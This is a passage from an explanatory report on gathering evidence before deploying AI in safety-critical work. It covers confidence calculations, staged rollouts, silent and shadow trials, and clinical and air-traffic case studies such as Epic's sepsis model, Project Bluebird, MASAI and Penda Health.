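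Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the 275 million miles. Suppose that before road testing, engineers are 90% confident that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the cars are as deadly as human drivers and just miss the required standard. The odds that the cars are 100 times safer are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1.

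Over 69 million miles, the deadlier cars have about a 47% chance of causing no deaths, while the safer ones have a 99% chance. A record with no deaths is therefore 2.1 times as likely from the safer cars, just enough to raise the odds that the cars are the safer kind from 9:1 to 19:1. Engineers who start at 9:1 need only those 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. Engineers who start with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, more than the RAND figure.

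Most of the final 95% was therefore there at the start, so the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for the initial 90%. Strigini (2025) showed at a June workshop how much a little doubt matters. If engineers claim a failure rate of one in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100, the believable rate is about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to the doubt about the analysis. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that thorough assessments can be badly mistaken.

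For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple safety monitor, built without machine learning, that engineers can check by conventional methods. One example is a monitor that stops a truck before it hits a wall. A simple monitor that recognises a missed tumour is harder to imagine, so a hospital will usually have less justification for starting at 90% confidence.

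### Letting confidence grow with the operation

A gate only has to establish that a system is likely to get through the next stage without an accident, which takes much less evidence than establishing that it is safe for its whole operating life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how far ahead an operator can expect safe operation, given an accident-free record.

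The calculation starts with an assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has none, it will never cause the kind of accident in question. If it has one, the worst case is a fault that causes accidents rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause one soon. Assessors who begin with 92% confidence can be 95% sure of no accident over a future period about five times as long as the accident-free record. If they begin with 82% confidence, that period is only as long as the record, and with 50%, it is only a fifth as long.

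The supported period is measured in vehicle-months of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That makes 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use those up. If the company instead adds ten vehicles every month, the supported period shrinks to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. A manager can use these figures to justify refusing a faster expansion.

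The method suits a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, where the task is narrow and engineers seldom change the system. A single accident removes all of the confidence, because it proves that the system had a fault. For cars on public roads, nobody could credibly claim a high chance that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore allow a weaker starting belief, that the accident rate is very low, and rely on the approximation only for a short early period with a few test vehicles.

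### Limiting the loss while evidence accumulates

Even a gate that proves little can be worth having, because the stage after it limits the damage. The expected harm in a stage is:

cases × error rate × share of errors not caught

Suppose a hospital's tool has renewed 250 prescriptions without a harmful error, so the upper limit on its harmful error rate is 1.2%. The hospital allows at most one expected harmed patient per stage, even if the error rate is at that limit. A pharmacist who checks every renewal catches 90% of harmful errors. The next stage can then have 1 ÷ (0.012 × 0.1), or about 830 renewals, compared with 83 without the pharmacist.

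If the tool completes each checked stage without an error, and later audits confirm this, the limits grow as follows.

| Clean cases so far | Upper limit on error rate | Next stage, with the pharmacist | Next stage, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 830 cases | 83 cases |
| 1,080 | 0.28% | 3,600 cases | 360 cases |
| 4,680 | 0.064% | 15,600 cases | 1,560 cases |

With the pharmacist's check, each stage can be more than three times as long as the record so far, but without it, only a third as long as that record. A hospital that drops the check should therefore cut the number of cases at the same time, although managers will usually want to drop it so that the hospital can handle more.

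Suppose the tool makes a harmful error once in 100 renewals and was lucky in the first 250. In the 830-renewal stage, it would make about eight such errors. The pharmacist would catch seven or eight of them, and on average fewer than one patient would be harmed. The chance that the pharmacist would catch none, leaving the hospital unaware of the problem, is less than one in 1,000. If the hospital had gone straight to 100,000 unchecked renewals a year, the same tool would have harmed about 1,000 patients a year.

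Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, defend a similar trade-off. They would accept a car whose expected safety is good but uncertain, provided that feedback after deployment quickly reduces the uncertainty, whereas traditional safety engineering requires the first unit sold to be safe enough already. Their approach depends on harm becoming visible before the stage ends. If missed tumours take a year to come to light, a three-month stage will record none, however many the tool misses.

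Capping the number of cases also does not limit the damage a single accident can do. One bad switching action could start a blackout, so a grid company would need to limit where the tool works as well as how often it acts.

### What can make the count misleading

All these calculations treat the cases as independent. If the 250 renewals came from 50 patients, each with the same prescription five times, and the tool always gave each patient the same answer, the hospital would have only 50 independent cases. The upper limit would be 5.8% instead of 1.2%. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. A hospital can take the simpler precaution of counting patients as well as prescriptions.

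A tool with a good average can also do badly on a small group of patients. If 2% of patients have severe kidney disease, 250 renewals will include about five of them. Even if the tool makes no errors on those five, the upper limit on its error rate for kidney patients is 45%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 error-free cases, which the hospital would need about 15,000 ordinary renewals to collect. Deliberately testing more kidney patients would be much quicker. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for automated driving that estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

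A manager who checks a tool's results every week and stops at the first pass gives it many chances to pass by luck. The invented grid company in the first section wanted at least 98% of proposals to clear the overload. A tool that succeeds 97% of the time has a 56% chance of reaching that score on its first 50 proposals, but only about an 11% chance on its first 500. The manager can limit this risk by fixing the number of cases in advance, or by planning a few checks and making each one stricter. With five checks, requiring 99% confidence at each keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5%.

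Restarting the count after every failure has a similar effect. A tool that makes a harmful error once in 100 cases will produce 250 clean cases in a row after about 1,130 cases on average. Failures have to stay in the record, where even one can greatly increase the testing required. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, with the same 90% starting confidence, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that the best possible car would cause one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be so unlikely with such a car that it counts heavily against the engineers' original belief.

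The record contains only the errors that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of the harmful errors, finding none in 250 cases gives an upper limit of about 2.4% on the harmful error rate, compared with 1.2% if they catch them all. A hospital could measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases, as long as they resemble the tool's real ones.

Deciding what counts as an error can be difficult too, as it was with engine shutdowns and test drivers' takeovers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record a failure without specifying whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. They assumed in their calculations that the reviewers' judgements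 were correct, so mistaken reviews would add more error.

Finally, the system or its surroundings may change during the count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that a test record supports a reliability claim only for the software version that produced it. Others let part of the record carry over. If assessors are 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one with 69 million clean miles, Zhao and colleagues would require about 19 million more. If they are only 80% sure, the figure is 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. It is higher because the strong initial belief applied only to the old version, and 80% confidence in the update does not make up for losing it.

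A change of conditions can wipe out almost as much evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. With assessors 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 summer ones. Under the strict rule, a hospital that handles 1,000 renewals a month would have to start again whenever the vendor updated its tool. If the updates were monthly, the hospital could never get its upper limit below 0.3%.

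## Tests before the AI affects anything

Operators can start collecting cases before an AI system has any influence. They can run it on past records, let it act in a simulator, or give it live data and hide its outputs. Errors in these tests hurt nobody, so engineers can let a poor system fail.

### Past records, from other places and later dates

A test on past records shows whether a model can find answers that are already known. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data, often a fifth, and build the model on the rest. Testing on the held-back part shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples. It doesn't show whether the model will work in another hospital or next year, because the held-back cases come from the same wards, machines and months as the others. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a model may learn to recognise the machine,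 which will raise its score on the random test.

External validation uses records from places that had no part in building the model. *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology* lists what can differ between hospitals, including the patients, how common the disease is, the imaging equipment and clinicians' decisions. Testing on records from later dates matters too, because a model in use is applied only to patients who arrive after its development has finished.

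In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

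In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Michigan's result was not unusual. The meta-analysis of three studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, found a combined result of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from single validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital at the top of that range could have recommended the model in good faith to one at the bottom, where it performed worse than chance.

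One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise too late for a warning to help. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed this and other problems, and that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had made that adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

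| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old model reached only 0.65 to 0.84 in the same hospitals, so the new one is an improvement. But the differences between sites are still large enough to matter. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would get many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

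The site with the best AUROC also did not have the highest share of correct alerts. Out of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 18 involve sepsis. The model flags 11 of those and wrongly flags about 4% of the other 982, or 39 patients. In Oregon, 64 encounters in 1,000 involve sepsis, and the model flags 38 of those and wrongly flags about 112 others. Oregon's model raises about three times as many false alarms, but a flagged patient there is more likely to have sepsis because sepsis is more common.

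Results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The table counts an encounter as a success if the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse wants to know whether the patient is in danger now. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of high scores. Both figures are correct, so whoever sets the gate has to choose in advance which one to use.

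Two features of the study probably make the new model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back. These were 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. The new model's alerts were also live during the study. To count as sepsis, a case had to include a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. An alert could also be counted as a false alarm if it led to early treatment that prevented the organ damage the definition requires. Testing the model without showing anyone its output avoids both effects.

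By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results.

### Simulation and the air traffic exam

Past records can't show the result of an instruction that nobody gave. In a simulator, the AI can give that instruction, see the result and give the next one, so the test covers a sequence of its own decisions. A good result is stronger evidence the more closely the simulator resembles the real operation.

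Project Bluebird has put unusual effort into checking that resemblance. It is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They have built a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that draws on data from the real one. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin uses records of more than 20 million flights to reproduce the high-altitude airspace that controllers manage from the London Area Control Centre.

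Real aircraft don't climb and descend exactly as predicted, because their weight, the wind and the pilot's reaction time vary. The twin therefore gives simulated aircraft a realistic range of behaviour. If they always flew as predicted, an AI agent could learn to rely on gaps between aircraft that wouldn't exist in real traffic.

The team checks the twin by comparing simulated flights with real ones excluded from the model's training data. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the distributions of simulated and real times to the bottom of the descent differed by about 32 seconds on one distance measure. In a separate test on a week of traffic from 2019, the twin's most likely prediction of the rate of descent was off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. The smaller error doesn't establish that the twin is accurate enough, and no regulator has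 set an error limit for this kind of simulator.

Instructors at NATS's college suggested an error limit for simulated training exercises. An aircraft in the twin may be up to 500 feet too high or low and up to 2.5 nautical miles to one side of where the college's own simulator would put it. Both distances are half the minimum that controllers must keep between aircraft, and the instructors judged that smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. The average error in all 31 practice exercises was well inside these limits. This kind of threshold is better than a general accuracy score because it is based on the decision the simulator has to support.

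Emergencies are less well covered. Someone has to manually set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and aircraft straying into the airspace. The busier low-altitude airspace around London's airports exists only in simplified form. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, organise the evidence into something like a safety case, but for the claim that the twin is realistic enough for its uses. They say they do not yet claim to have shown this.

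Bluebird's agents are also tested on an exam adapted from one for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the exam, which is based on the assessment for the five-month basic course that trainee controllers take at NATS. An agent controls traffic in three simulated half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches each exercise and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then reads the instructor's reports and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

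To check whether instructors graded consistently, the team had at least seven of them independently grade the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had a moderate average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be chance. They were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. The moderate agreement is a good reason to have a second person make the final decision.

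Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient flight plans. Neither learned its method from data as a neural network does. Falcon passed only coordination, and Hawk passed nothing. After its developers revised it, Hawk retook the exam in August and passed everything except safety.

Hawk kept every aircraft far enough apart in that second exam, so a test that counted only losses of separation would have given it a perfect mark. Hawk failed because the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when it had not *ensured* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, a pilot responds slowly or the wind changes. Hawk's aircraft sometimes stayed apart only because nothing unexpected happened.

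The improvement is probably a little less impressive than it looks. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so the August exam probably reused exercises that Hawk's developers had already received written comments on. New exercises would have been a stricter test.

The exam also showed that one agent planned too slowly. The twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, which is useful for training, but an instructor has to watch at normal speed, and the agent must respond in time. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation industry's trade body, CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon said the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up. He attributed the problem to processing power and considered the design sound. He may be right, but a control room would still have to reject an agent that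 can't plan well in real time.

Hawk would not be ready to control traffic even if it passed the exam, because people who pass the basic course still go on to more training. The exam also doesn't test abilities that nearly every trainee has, such as noticing that a radar reading makes no sense. An agent could pass without them, so it may need tests that human trainees don't.

Power-grid researchers share a benchmark, Learning to Run a Power Network, which is a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. Competitors submit software that runs a simulated grid through changing supply and demand, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. In some rounds, an opposing program disconnects lines without warning. The AlphaZero-based assistant described earlier, which shows operators candidate switching actions, won the 2022 competition. In its developers' own tests, it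 reduced by 60% the average change that operators had to make to power stations' output.

That result shows that the method can find useful switching actions on a larger problem than the 14-node grid of Subramanian and colleagues. But a competition ranks entries against each other, and the winner may still cause too many blackouts. The air traffic exam compares agents with a standard the profession already recognizes. Grid operators could do the same by testing the winning software in the simulator sessions they use to train and assess their staff.

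### Setting up a shadow run

Shadow running shows whether a system works on live data as it arrives. In stored records, a blood result may carry the time when a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A model tested on those records would therefore use the result two hours before it was actually available.

A shadow run usually goes like this:

1. Engineers freeze the version of the model and write down the question, the pass mark and the rule for stopping.
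2. They connect the model to live data through a link that runs in one direction only.
3. They hide its outputs from everyone who makes decisions about the same cases.
4. They store each output with its time and the inputs behind it, before anybody knows the outcome.
5. When the outcomes are known, they compare them with the outputs, and experts examine the errors.

The third step is easy to get wrong in a small department, where the researcher and the doctor may be the same person. A doctor who has seen the prediction may order an extra test because of it, in which case the trial is no longer silent.

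British hospitals have used a shadow run to test software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in which radiologists could not see the software's outputs and reviewers examined them afterwards. The hospitals used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the safety case, a document that the health service requires and that someone had to approve.

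### The silent trial that found a file format

The best-known example of a silent trial finding a serious fault comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine doesn't drain properly. It goes away in many of them, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from the ultrasound images which children will need an operation.

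The developers used 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children to build and test a model that detects obstructed kidneys. On a random fifth of this data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. It caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. From August to December 2020, the team ran it silently on new patients, with a separate research group recording its predictions while doctors treated the children as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50 because the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

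The team looked first at the patients. The new children were younger, 35 weeks old on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

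No doctor would have diagnosed a child differently because of the file format. A larger random test on the original images would not have revealed the problem, and in live use the model would have sent every family the same warning.

The team had measured the 0.85 on the same data it used to find the fault, so it retrained the model with those cases included and ran a second silent trial on 711 new examinations. The AUROC recovered to 0.91, but at the chosen threshold the model cleared only 54% of the healthy kidneys, compared with 69% in the original test, so it would still have falsely flagged nearly half of them. The second trial also included only 28 children with obstructed kidneys. Even if the model had missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 10%.

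*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after building it, covers silent trials along with external validation and monitoring. It maps the studies without calculating a combined result, because their designs varied so much and researchers used the same terms differently. It therefore gives no overall rate at which silent trials find faults as serious as the one in Toronto. The Toronto case shows that a silent trial can catch a disastrous fault, but a hospital should not assume that the typical model falls from 0.90 to 0.50, since trials with dramatic results are more likely to become well known.

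### How long it should last

It is better to end a shadow run when the system has processed enough of each kind of case that could make it fail, including the rare ones, than to fix the length in advance. Project plans often set a fixed length, such as three months. The team has to list the kinds of cases before the run starts.

The fictional grid company from the first section had 600 overloads in two years, or 300 a year. Suppose its engineers want to test the switching tool on at least 30 cases in each difficult condition. This is a modest requirement, because by the 3/n rule a tool that handles all 30 without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%.

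| Condition | Cases a year | Time to collect 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance crew has locked a switch open | 60 | 6 months |
| Some measurements arrive late | 30 | 1 year |
| A storm has already disconnected a line | 15 | 2 years |
| The company is restoring the grid after a blackout | 1 every 20 years | 600 years |

A three-month run would include about four overloads during storms, or none in a calm summer. The storm figure is also optimistic, because 15 overloads might come from only three storms and be very similar.

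The company could move to the advisory stage after one year instead of two, keeping storms out of the tool's operational domain while the shadow run continues for storms alone. It could also test storms in a simulator. Restoration after a blackout will never produce enough live cases, so any evidence about it has to come from simulation and drills. Hospitals can also create rare cases for testing. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for tests on deliberately difficult images, such as scans badly distorted by a metal implant, before a model leaves the silent stage.

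Waiting for slow outcomes can lengthen a test more than waiting for rare cases. A child whose kidney looks harmless in December may need surgery two years later, so a prediction of surgery that was counted as an error in December would turn out to be correct. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier result that is correlated with the one that matters. For kidneys, that might be whether the swelling has grown at the next ultrasound. This saves time, but the hospital needs evidence that the early result predicts the later one.

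### When one decision changes the next

Shadow running is simplest when each output can be judged separately. A sepsis score at noon doesn't change the patient if nobody sees it, so the score at one o'clock is a fair test too. Air traffic control is harder to test this way, because if the agent would turn an aircraft left and the human controller turns it right, all the agent's later outputs are based on a situation it would not have created.

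Project Bluebird plans to deal with this by combining a shadow run with its simulator, a digital twin. According to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an agent will receive live information about real flights over Britain, but its instructions will go to copies of the aircraft in the simulator. Data can only flow out of the operations room, not into it. Researchers will compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty.

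The team had already rehearsed with past traffic. In the rehearsal, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above it. The controllers afterwards commented on the agent's work. The live trial was due in 2026. In January of that year, Keane and colleagues still listed it as an aim and believed it would be the first of its kind in the world.

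The longer such a trial runs, the more it depends on the simulator. The copies are close to the real aircraft in the first minute, but twenty minutes later the agent may have sent many of them where the real aircraft didn't go, and nobody can check their positions against radar. Controllers in neighbouring sectors also respond to the real aircraft, and may leave no room for the copies. Researchers could limit both problems by restarting the agent from the real positions every few minutes, but they would then learn less about how well it plans ahead.

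A grid tool would have the same difficulty. If an operator chooses a different switching action from the one the tool proposed, the tool's next proposal is based on the grid as the operator left it. A shadow run can therefore test individual proposals, but not the effect of following the tool's proposals for an hour.

### Agreement with people, and what people would do

Many of these tests score the AI against human decisions, which can be wrong. The Toronto trial counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons had decided to operate on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this decision depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines of the time. If surgeons operated on some children who would have recovered anyway, a model that learned to recommend those operations would score well.

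Agreement with operators is also a less reliable measure of the AI's accuracy than it seems. Suppose operators make the right decision in 90% of cases and the AI agrees with them in 90%. If the AI repeats all their mistakes and is wrong whenever it disagrees, it is right in only 80% of cases. If it disagrees exactly when they are mistaken, and finds the right answer each time, it is right in all of them. To find out which scenario is closer to the truth, experts have to judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should also judge a sample of the agreements, since the AI and the operators may both be wrong.

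*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a method that can sometimes estimate from past records what would have happened if people had followed the AI. In the simplest version, researchers keep only the cases in which the doctor did what the AI would have recommended, and weight each one by 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that a doctor would make that choice for a similar patient. If doctors gave a drug to one in ten similar patients and the AI would give it to all of them, each treated patient counts ten times.

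The estimate is reliable only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked stronger without recording that, the drug will appear to work better than it does. If no doctor ever made the choice the AI recommends, there are no cases to weight.

Even a correct recommendation helps only if someone uses it well. The second sepsis model gave its warnings a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital. That extra time could save lives, but not if nurses have learned to ignore the warnings. Staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues also calculated how many alerts would remain if the system sent no more for eight hours after each one. Their calculation helps a hospital estimate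 the workload, but not how many alerts a tired nurse would still read.

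## Trials with people at the advisory and supervised stages

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of an AI system and the people who act on its output, because chance determines who works with the AI. Such trials have had much more encouraging results in breast screening than in general clinics.

### A breast-screening trial with a gate inside it

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each examination. Nearly all the examinations are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

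In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. They alone decided which women to call back for more tests, so the AI was at the advisory stage for that decision. But the software also determined that only one radiologist would read the examinations of 92% of the women. Nobody reviewed that choice case by case, so the same system was past the advisory stage in assigning readers.

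In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues planned to analyse safety once 80,000 women had joined, because single reading might miss cancers. The ordinary programme found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had dropped to three. The AI group's rate was 6.1, so they continued.

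That threshold was lenient, because at three per 1,000, radiologists would have found about 80 fewer cancers than usual among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The check also came late, after three-quarters of the eventual participants had had their mammograms. An earlier formal check would have been noisy, because with 10,000 women in each group, the researchers could have expected only about 50 cancers per group. Throughout the trial, they monitored the overall recall rate, since a fall below its usual 2.1% could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

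| Analysis | Measure | AI group | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 80,020 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Detection, 105,915 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Detection, 105,915 women | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Final, 105,915 women | Cancers between screenings per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists working with the AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some small ones would never have made the woman ill, and finding them leads to needless treatment. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and about half of the increase in non-invasive ones was in the high-grade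 kind, which is more likely to become dangerous.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening. Measuring them took two more years of follow-up, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial would pass if AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than screening with two readers. The observed number was 12% lower, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial passed narrowly, with the top of the range just under the 20% limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with two readers, but chance could easily produce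 a difference of 11.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, the drop in interval cancers would have been much closer to 76. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, perhaps at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The next screening round should help to distinguish these possibilities.

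MASAI is still the best evidence that an advisory stage can work in a live service. Its main limits are that it used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one version of the software and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, so the benefit is probably not limited to one Swedish clinic. The reliance on one software version is harder to address, because nearly five years passed between the first mammogram and the final result. Lång and colleagues are keeping the images so that researchers can run later versions on them, which will test the new versions' scores but not how radiologists respond to them.

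Among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. Letting the AI clear these women by itself would remove about two-thirds of the remaining reading. But the radiologists knew that the software had rated these examinations as low risk. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence them, in the hope of fewer false alarms at low scores and fewer missed cancers at high ones. Low scores may also have led the radiologists to overlook some cancers, so six is the minimum number in that group. Before removing the last reader, a hospital would need to know how many of the interval cancers had low scores.

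Other researchers have kept the human readings independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design where two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scores above a set threshold goes to a joint discussion. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings and shows how each performs alone, but it still requires both human readings.

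### Two trials of one assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 the company gave them AI Consult, a large language model assistant that commented on a visit when they asked. They used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but in many cases the clinician had ignored correct advice.

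In January 2025, a new version began checking the record automatically as the clinician filled it in. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda randomly assigned this version to half the clinicians in each clinic. It ran in shadow mode for the others, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

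At first the alerts changed little. Clinicians who could see them finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as clinicians who could not. Part of the problem was technical, as the tool responded too slowly to be useful when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the prompts to avoid needless alerts. Starting in March, Penda also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

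Independent doctors then rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

A hospital might have dropped the tool if it had judged it on the first month. If it had looked only at the later weeks, it would have expected too much from installing the software alone. The faster software and the coaching came close together, so it is harder to tell which one made the difference. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

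A more serious doubt is that the doctors rated care from written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group. The raters were also strict. The published figures imply that they found a treatment error in more than half of the comparison group's visits. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

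Two patients in the safety reports died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced red alerts that recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when the alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group. AI Consult had raised several red alerts, but shadow mode hid them from the clinician. Anyone planning a comparison that hides alerts should decide beforehand whether some are serious enough to show the clinician anyway.

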